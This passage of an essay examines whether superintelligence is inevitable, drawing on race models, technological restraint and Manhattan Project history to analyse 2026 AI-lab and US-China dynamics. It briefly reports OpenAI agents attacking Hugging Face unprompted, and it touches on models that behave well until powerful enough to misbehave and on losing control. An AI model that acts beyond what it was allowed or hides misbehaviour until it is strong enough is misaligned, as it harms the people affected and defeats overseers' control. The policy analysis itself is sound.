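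Two reluctant actors are unlikely to build the technology within 20 years, but very likely to build it within 200. For any p above zero, the chance that they build it approaches 100 per cent over time. This is roughly Bostrom's conjecture, and it depends on p staying above zero throughout.

The assumption of independence matters even more. It means that no actor affects the others and that nothing affects them all at once, but a treaty or a taboo would. Suppose there is an even chance that a taboo takes hold and cuts each of the five actors' yearly chance from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. After 20 years, the chance that the technology exists is about 10 per cent with the taboo and 87 per cent without it, or 48 per cent overall. Treating the five actors as independent, each with the average rate of 1.05 per cent, gives 65 per cent, which exaggerates how likely the technology is.

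The actors can also influence each other in the opposite direction. Fear of a German bomb made the Americans try much harder. Real actors also differ in how keen they are. An actor with a 20 per cent chance of building the technology each year would almost certainly build it within 20 years on its own, so a treaty that left that actor out would achieve very little.

AI companies are not independent of one another. They hire each other's researchers, read many of the same papers and buy chips from the same few suppliers, and several of the largest are subject to US law. A new method therefore tends to spread to all of them, but a law or a chip shortage could slow most of them together. Only a few companies can now afford to train the largest models, but the cost of training a model of any given ability tends to fall, which allows more organizations to train one.

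### Competition and technological determinism

The model takes p as given, but Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, has suggested why it might be high. His paper *On Technological Determinism* (2015) examines a family of views in which technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Dafoe points out that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss each other's work, and he tries to separate the claims it covers.

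His typology is based mainly on how far technology develops outside anyone's deliberate control and how far it shapes the society that uses it. A person can accept a strong claim about one and reject a strong claim about the other. For example, someone might believe that the bomb transformed politics between the great powers, but also that a handful of people chose to build it and could have chosen not to. The inevitability argument depends on the strong claim about control, and evidence that technology has changed society does not support that claim.

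Dafoe also argues that the answer depends on the scale of the study. Historians who study a single project closely find accidents, quarrels and choices, while those who compare whole continents over centuries find that the societies that survive have adopted many of the same technologies. He attributes this broader pattern to economic and military competition, a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. Groups that adopt effective tools grow richer and stronger, and others have to copy them or risk defeat. Nobody needs to want the overall result, and a group that objects to a technology may lose to one that doesn't.

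Japan is a common example. Its armies used large numbers of guns in the late sixteenth century, but after the country was unified its rulers restricted their manufacture, and for two centuries no foreign enemy forced them to change course. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Historians disagree about how far the country gave up guns, but the timing fits Dafoe's account that people have more freedom to restrain a weapon while they have no serious competitor.

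This is a better argument than Altman's sentence because it explains why only some possible technologies spread. A technology that gives its owner a clear advantage over rivals should be hard to resist, and AI probably gives that advantage. But competition selects among tools that people already have, so it explains the spread of nuclear weapons better than the decision to build the first one. Competition also corrects mistakes only after someone has made them, so it would not stop people from trying to build a superintelligence that would destroy everybody, including them.

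### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers' expectations, collected counterexamples in her essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She lists seemingly valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning, the genetic modification of people and some medical research. The United States, for example, barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, later collected more cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations.

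Critics usually reply that such technologies were only delayed, or that they offered little to the people who would have had to build them. Human cloning fits the second objection well. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, and in 2018 a Chinese team reported that it had cloned monkeys by the same general method, so cloning a person is probably feasible, but nobody is known to have done it. Many countries forbid human cloning, though the United States has no federal law against it. Few people have much reason to break the taboo, because a cloned child would give a company or an army no advantage and the attempt would carry a high risk of miscarriage and deformity.

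Orion, the spaceship driven by nuclear bombs, is a more mixed case. In *Death of a Project* (1965), Freeman Dyson wrote that "a major expansion of human technology has been suppressed for political reasons", which he thought had not happened before in modern history. The 1963 test ban made it illegal to fly the ship, but the project already had very few supporters with money. Dyson also blamed the Defense Department and NASA, which had the money to build it and did not want it. The Soviet Union did not build one either.

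Nuclear weapons are harder for the critics to explain, because states value them. President Kennedy said in March 1963 that he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today, counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons. Sweden had a serious programme and gave it up in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. American protection, American pressure and the Non-Proliferation Treaty all seem to have helped limit the spread. Kennedy was predicting what might happen if such efforts failed, so the lower number is evidence that they can work, not that the danger was imaginary.

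However, this evidence is about whether *every* state that can build a bomb will do so. The inevitability argument requires only one builder, and the United States had already built the bomb in 1945. The strongest evidence against the argument would therefore be cases where something was feasible and very useful to its builder, but nobody built it. Such cases are rare. Oppenheimer's committee advised against developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, which might have led to one, but Truman overruled the committee within three months.

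Restraint sometimes only delays a technology, as it did with the streptococcus trials, which eventually resumed, but a delay of several decades can be very valuable. If Kennedy's forecast had come true, there would have been many more chances of a nuclear war in the 1970s. Those years passed without one, whatever happens later. Some advocates of an AI pause want only enough time to learn how to control the models, so a delay would satisfy them.

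People can also lose a technology they already have. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), drawing on interviews with American weapons designers. The designers relied on judgment, never fully written down, that they had gained from years of calculations and tests. Other countries' programmes usually took longer than expected, even with help. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped for long enough and the designers did not pass on their skills, people would have to partly reinvent nuclear weapons to make them again.

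The United States later lost some of its own knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. When it set out to refurbish a missile warhead in the 2000s, it needed a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the people who understood it had retired or left. Relearning the process took years and delayed the refurbishment.

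But reinvention might not take long. In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from published information. They produced a credible design in about two and a half years. They did not have to obtain plutonium or build the bomb, which are the harder parts for most countries.

The researchers who train large AI models also depend on experience that they don't write down, so they would probably lose some of their skill during a long halt. But a finished model is a computer file, and anyone who has a copy and enough computers can run it without knowing how to make another. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a halt might therefore slow the development of larger models, but there is hardly any hope of getting rid of those that companies have already released for download.

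AI is also more attractive to its builders than most of the technologies on Grace's list. Nuclear power is probably the closest of her examples, since it can also make a lot of money. Regulation and public opposition slowed it greatly in the United States, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China kept building new ones. If AI followed that pattern, some countries would hold back while others kept developing it.

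### Alexandr Wang's objection

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, publicly rejected the inevitability argument in November 2026. He wrote on 22 November that superintelligence was "arriving". He also criticised a "lazy" form of thinking within the industry, which holds that superintelligence is inevitable and the only problem left is to develop it safely, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Wang thought the whole industry would probably have to act very differently from its "default path". The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

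Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, compared AI with the bomb in the same essay. He was reacting to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Wang wrote that many physicists would agree that "the discovery of the atomic bomb" was a homework problem by comparison. Oppenheimer would have disputed the word "discovery", because he did not consider the bomb one. His sentence about the deep things in science fits a proof much better than it fits the bomb, since a proof is something people find.

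It is not clear how much of the inevitability argument Wang rejects. Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that he considers the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable "likely solved", so he accepts that superintelligence is possible in the strong sense. He also expects AI to automate AI research. He may deny only that people must hand control of society to AI once superintelligence arrives. In that case, he would not be disputing the prediction that someone will build it, although his criticism of the industry seems to be aimed at that prediction.

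Wang cited Meta's delay of its Muse model by several months and its support for a voluntary safety accord that its main competitors had also signed. He also cited a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for all AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of having AI improve itself. An accord and a shared limit on how companies use computing power would make their decisions depend on each other. But the accord has no legal force, and Zuckerberg's proposal works only if other companies adopt it.

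Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, agreed with the general direction of Wang's essay but told Common Dreams that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wanted the companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate an agreement with China. Opponents of such a pause argue that China would then develop superintelligence first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, answered that China is worried about the danger too, and that it is too early to give up on an international agreement.

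## Racing against a rival

The fear that China would overtake the United States during an AI pause resembles earlier American fears of Germany and, after 1945, of the Soviet Union. Historians now know that Germany gave up on building a bomb early in the war. The Soviet Union did race to build one, largely in response to the American bomb, but the Soviet lead in missiles that alarmed Americans in the late 1950s did not exist.

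### The German programme

The German army took over the country's uranium research when war broke out in September 1939. For about two years, German physicists kept roughly level with the British and Americans, according to Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). Roosevelt approved a crash programme in October 1941, but a few months later German army officials concluded that uranium would not give them a weapon in time to use in the war, and they handed most of the research back to civilian institutes.

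In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German nuclear programme, briefed Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer wrote in his memoirs that the physicists asked for surprisingly little money. He dropped the idea of a bomb that autumn, after they told him not to count on anything for three or four years. A small group went on trying to build a reactor, but even its last experiment, in early 1945, did not sustain a chain reaction. Fermi's team in Chicago had sustained one in December 1942.

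Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, so nearly all the American work took place after Germany had abandoned a large-scale effort. The Americans had sensible reasons to fear that Germany was still pursuing one. Germans had discovered fission, Heisenberg had stayed in Germany, and the German army held uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a Norwegian factory that made heavy water, a material useful in reactors.

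In late 1943 Groves set up an intelligence mission, Alsos, to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how close Germany was to a bomb. Its scientific head was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist. In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. Goudsmit concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. British intelligence had reached a similar conclusion by early 1944, but Groves wanted more certainty than either finding gave him. He got it in April 1945, when Alsos seized about 1,100 tons of uranium ore in a German salt-mining town.

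Goudsmit recalled in his memoir, *Alsos* (1947), telling an American officer how wonderful it was that the Germans had no bomb, because the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

### Why the Americans went on

Very few people knew what Alsos had found. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos around the end of 1944, was one of them, but most of his colleagues had no reason to reconsider until Germany surrendered in May 1945. Groves and his superiors had read the reports, so secrecy can't explain why they went on.

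The Allies already had Japan in mind as a target. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed where to use the first bomb, and the general view was that it should fall on a Japanese fleet in the Pacific. The members thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb might be used against Japan "after mature consideration". But they had not ruled out Germany. Groves later said that in December 1944 Roosevelt told him to be ready to use the bomb on Germany if the European war was still going on.

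Money also gave officials reasons to finish the bomb. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt that the project had cost almost $2 billion and that Congress would investigate it relentlessly if it failed. Officials who stopped then would have had to explain enormous factories that had produced nothing. A more respectable reason to continue was that most of the money had already been spent, so finishing the bomb would cost little compared with another year of war.

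Some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. At Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954, Groves testified that within about two weeks of taking charge he had no doubt "that Russia was our enemy", and that he had run the project on that basis. He said this at the height of the Cold War, when it made him look farsighted. But by May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was writing in his diary that the bomb could strengthen the American position with Stalin. Historians still dispute how much this influenced the decision to use the bomb. Most think that officials already meant to use it on Japan and saw leverage over Stalin as an extra advantage.

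Any of these motives could have kept the project going on its own. Fear of Germany led the Americans to build factories, train a workforce and plan for the bomb's use. By the time that fear turned out to be wrong, none of this depended on Germany.

### The Soviet response

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet programme, draws on Soviet documents and interviews. Soviet spies in Britain reported on the bomb from the autumn of 1941. In 1942 a young physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to Stalin that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, which he took as a sign that they were working on it in secret. Stalin approved a project that year, and Igor Kurchatov became its scientific head in 1943. The project remained small, even though Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing the laboratory's secrets to Soviet intelligence.

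Stalin had known for years that the Americans were trying to build an atomic bomb, but he began an all-out effort to match them only after they used one on Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, his government put the police chief Lavrentii Beria in charge of that effort. According to an account that Holloway quotes, Stalin told Kurchatov and the munitions minister that "the equilibrium has been destroyed" and asked for a bomb in the shortest possible time.

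The United States had raced to build the bomb before Germany, which was not racing, and the bomb then gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to start. American restraint might not have kept the Soviet Union from building its own, and Holloway doubts that Stalin would have given up the idea for any agreement on offer after the war. But the Soviet Union might have gone more slowly, since its leaders would have had less proof that the weapon worked and less reason to feel threatened.

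The history of the hydrogen bomb better supports the case for racing. Soviet physicists were working on one by 1948, before Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would pursue it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have treated any American move to stop as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the restraint that Oppenheimer's committee recommended in 1949 would have delayed the Americans and gained them little. Nobody proposed a halt to Stalin, so Sakharov's opinion is about the best evidence available of how he would have responded.

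### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Politicians and journalists began to talk about a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

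The estimates described what Soviet industry could build if it tried, but many readers took them as forecasts. Photographs from spy planes had made President Eisenhower sceptical, but the planes had covered too little of the country to prove that the missiles weren't there. Satellites soon gave better coverage, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably nearer four. The United States had several times as many.

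By then Kennedy was president and already building more missiles. His administration settled on 1,000 of the new Minuteman type, even though it knew the gap was in America's favour. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for this gap. After that failed, the Soviet Union built intercontinental missiles until it had more than the United States, around the end of the decade.

As with Alsos, better intelligence corrected the estimate without stopping the programme. But in 1961 the rival was partly responsible for the mistake, because Khrushchev had wanted the Americans to believe him.

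### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI might affect safety. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

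A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, each of which knows the other's capability, and that the stronger one leads by Δ. If the stronger team chooses safety level s, the weaker team can beat it only by dropping below s − Δ, because it has to make up the whole gap by cutting precautions. Winning at about that level is worth s − Δ to it. If it lets the stronger team win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). The weaker team therefore has no reason to cut its precautions and overtake as long as

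s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The stronger team wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the weaker one to overtake, so it chooses

s = Δ/e

or s = 1 if its lead is at least as large as e. This agrees with the formula in the paper, which applies to any number of teams because only the top two matter.

For example, a lead of 0.3 with full enmity (e = 1) gives a safety level of 0.3 and therefore a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent. In both cases the weaker team never builds anything, but the winner is less careful because that team is close behind.

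The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the risk is lower. The table shows the average risk of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas, depending on what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
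| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

At either level of enmity, a race between five teams is usually more dangerous than a race between two, whatever the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

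They were more surprised to find that information increases the danger. A team that knows nothing about its position can only guess what it would gain by cutting corners on safety. Once the teams know their capabilities, some discover that they are weak or that the race is close, and those teams have the most to gain from taking risks.

The Manhattan Project does not contradict this, even though American ignorance of the German programme did much to drive the project. The Americans had a definite but mistaken belief that the Germans might be ahead, whereas the model assumes that nobody is mistaken. In 1944 they learned that they had an enormous lead, which according to the model should have let them be as careful as they liked. They did not slow down, because they wanted the bomb for other reasons, which the model also leaves out.

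### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and his colleagues admit that real teams would have uncertain information and not feel the same enmity towards all their rivals. They also treat the race as a single decision. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race of many development steps, in which careless teams move faster at each step, so the distance to the finish matters. In that model the risk falls on the careless team itself. But Armstrong's model assumes that a disaster hurts all the teams equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out.

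*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the players go ahead however large the shared catastrophe would be, even though the shared risk would seem to give every team a reason to be careful. They go ahead partly because holding back would not protect them from a rival's ruinous mistake.

Readers of the blog LessWrong raised a more practical objection in a discussion filed under *ai arms race*. An AI that doesn't reliably do what people want is not much use, so developers have to do some safety work to make a product at all. This argument holds for everyday faults that customers notice, but it is less reassuring about a model that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. The readers also asked what would happen if a government regulator were added. A minimum safety level would help a great deal, because rivals couldn't get ahead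 by doing less safety work than it required.

Enmity between the teams is the easiest variable to influence. The paper suggests reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. OpenAI once promised to do something similar.

### OpenAI and Google

In 2015, Altman proposed what became OpenAI so that someone other than Google would build advanced AI first. His co-founder Elon Musk felt more strongly. In a 2017 email made public in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, reminded Musk of his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create "an AGI dictatorship". That worry corresponds to a value of e close to 1 in the model.

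In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A company that meant this would have an enmity near zero towards at least some rivals. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals qualified, and it has never stopped competing with anyone under the clause.

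OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep Google from winning, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave Google a strong reason to hurry, somewhat as Hiroshima had given Stalin one. Google had language models of its own but had been slow to release them. Its managers now declared a "code red", and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which was backing OpenAI, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Within five months of ChatGPT's release, Google had merged its two main AI laboratories.

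Unlike Germany in 1942, Google was a real competitor. It had bought DeepMind the year before Altman wrote his email, and DeepMind was openly trying to build AGI.

### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has long criticised the way people talk about an AI race. In 2018 he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that such talk could make governments less careful and less willing to cooperate, even if no race was under way. In "The most dangerous fiction", a 2026 book chapter, he argues that Americans have presented the United States and China as racing for superintelligence, despite weak evidence that China is doing so. He warns that China could come to believe this account and start racing.

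Chinese policy partly supports his view. In 2017 the government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its programmes have mostly promoted the use of AI in factories, hospitals and public services. A major plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, not for how intelligent it should become. Nobody has produced evidence of a Chinese state project to build superintelligence.

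Some Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said so in 2024, and the chief executive of Alibaba called it his company's main objective in 2025. Liang also said his problem was getting advanced chips, which the United States restricts, rather than money. And a state hiding a large programme would not announce it in a plan, though the huge data centres needed to train the largest models are hard to conceal.

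People can disagree about whether China is "racing" because the word has at least two meanings. China competes for markets, talent and military uses of AI, as it does in many technologies. The claim that matters for safety is that China is hurrying towards AGI and would continue even if the United States slowed down. As with the missile gap, evidence of a country's capabilities does not establish what it is doing with them.

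Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has mostly based his argument on what China could do. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also thought China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and saw no reason to boost its industry in the meantime.

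### The Manhattan Trap

Many supporters of a race to build superintelligence assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this and also assumes that states are rational and put their survival first. It argues that under these assumptions the race is self-defeating.

If a state could dominate all the others by building superintelligence, its rivals have good reason to stop it, by sabotage or even war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to increase the risk that the winner loses control of its AI. Even if the winner kept control, whoever ran the system would have enormous power, which would threaten the country's democracy.

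They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a country would rather have nobody race than win the race, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would rather win. The invented numbers in this table show how good each outcome is for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3 | 0 |
| US races (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
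| US races (trust dilemma) | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that China holds back, then in the trust dilemma holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better if p is more than one half. Each country would prefer to stop if it were fairly sure the other would too, so inspections that raise p could end the race. Such inspections would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would still do better by racing whatever the other did.

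The argument depends on how dangerous winning is. Suppose winning safely is worth 4, both sides holding back is worth 3, and the winner has a chance r of losing control of its AI, which is worth 0. Racing alone is worth 4(1 − r), which falls below 3 only when r is more than 25 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is 2 per cent can accept all the reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* and still see a prisoner's dilemma. War and damage to democracy would lower the value of winning further, but people disagree about those risks too.

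### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes the view that a country, usually the United States, should act mainly to reach AGI before others. A government that held this view would avoid rules that slowed its own companies and would try to slow its competitors. The view rests partly on the assumption that some other country is racing or soon will be.

A better argument for racing is that a larger lead makes safety easier, since the formula s = Δ/e implies that the further ahead the leader is, the more careful it can be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would leave time to deal with safety problems near the end. If China would race regardless, as Sakharov thought the Soviet Union would have done, an American slowdown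 would shrink the lead and could leave both countries less careful.

Widening a lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. The United States had a lead of several years in late 1944 and did not use it to slow down. Trying to get further ahead can also increase the rival's fear and hostility, or bring it into a race it had not joined. The argument for widening the lead is strongest for measures such as chip controls, which don't require the leader to build anything faster, although these also give China a reason to suspect American motives.

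There is also some doubt about what a lead in AI consists of. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He asks how a slightly better model would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would count for so little. His question had a clear answer for the atomic bomb, since a country either had one or did not.

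### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked his own industry to slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two developments had changed his mind. Since about that summer, AI had been getting better at helping to build the next generation of AI. In July, OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

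He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, and immediately committed Anthropic to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it, so their purpose in the trust dilemma is to raise p.

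Amodei also wanted to keep the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against stealing models or copying their abilities without permission. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that he thinks the size of that lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down.

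The heads of rival companies welcomed the essay. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), Hassabis saw the essay as the "right path forward" and connected it to his own plan for a body that would test frontier models before release. Amodei wanted an exemption from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors to agree on how fast they develop products. Altman answered that companies need not wait for one, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* He also told Fortune, in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while they compete.

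These replies committed the rivals to little. Letting in evaluators is a real concession, but none of the rivals said how much they would slow down. Critics also noted that the request came from the leader. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "Amodei’s company is currently winning that AI race." Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed with Amodei about the race but thought that companies should not be the ones to regulate it. A leader gains if everybody slows down together, because it stays ahead, but in the model the leader is also the one whose caution matters.

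### Trump's refusal

President Donald Trump turned the idea down the next day. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he allowed for some guardrails without naming any, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, also wanted safety measures, but not if they meant losing the lead over China.

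David Sacks, who had shaped the administration's AI policy, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to. According to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*, a Greek report based on The Washington Post, he said they should stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He had a point that a single company needs no permission, but each company gains from slowing down only if the others do the same, and the law makes that hard for them to arrange by themselves.

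China's government was no more welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That was partly true, since Amodei's plan included chip restrictions. The reaction shows how hard it is to ask a rival for trust while trying to stay ahead of it.

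Alberto compared the dispute to "Oppenheimer vs Truman". Like Truman in 1950, Trump had heard a warning from people who knew the technology and responded by pointing to the rival. But Oppenheimer was only an adviser, and once Truman had decided, the government's laboratories carried on without Oppenheimer's consent. Amodei runs the company that does the work, so he can slow it himself.

### Anthropic's delay

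He did so that autumn, announcing on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No security incident had caused the delay. In the essay announcing it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

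Anthropic also began to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later models. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller-scale research continued, so the delay will set Anthropic back by somewhat less than six weeks.

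*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considered six weeks a long delay because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he estimated that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If both estimates are right, an American company's closest rival is usually another American company, and that rival limits how careful it can be. China would become the closest rival only if the American companies agreed to slow down together. They could then spend a few months on safety and still be ahead.

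In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi also thinks the American lead is large enough to make the worry about China manageable. He argues that Anthropic races to the front so that others will copy its safety practices, but that this makes them race too. He would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would distinguish a trust dilemma from a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei has not answered directly, but two of his reasons for rejecting a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would apply even if China stopped too.

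Others wanted to go much further. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Within hours of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Google had released four frontier models since the middle of October, the last on 18 November.

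## Calculating the risk of catastrophe before a test

In Armstrong's model of a race, a careless winner can cause a disaster that harms every team. The Manhattan Project's physicists considered such a disaster in 1942, when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They could try to calculate the answer by hand, which most people who worry about AI cannot do.

### Teller's question

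Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe. Bethe recalled that about eight physicists were working at Berkeley that summer when Teller came into the office and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air hot enough to react too, the reaction could spread around the world.

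Oppenheimer called igniting the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and took a train to see Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. They met at Compton's holiday home on a Michigan lake, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so Bethe's answer depended on theory.

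Emil Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos, and by the time of the Trinity test the physicists were joking about the danger of igniting the atmosphere. Fermi offered to take bets on it. Bethe told Horgan that the possibility never crossed his mind that morning, because he was worried that the bomb would fizzle. But the flash was so much longer and brighter than James Conant expected that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

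Teller thought the first test, Trinity, had carried more risk than later ones would. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the physicists had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts" at Trinity.

### The report of 1946

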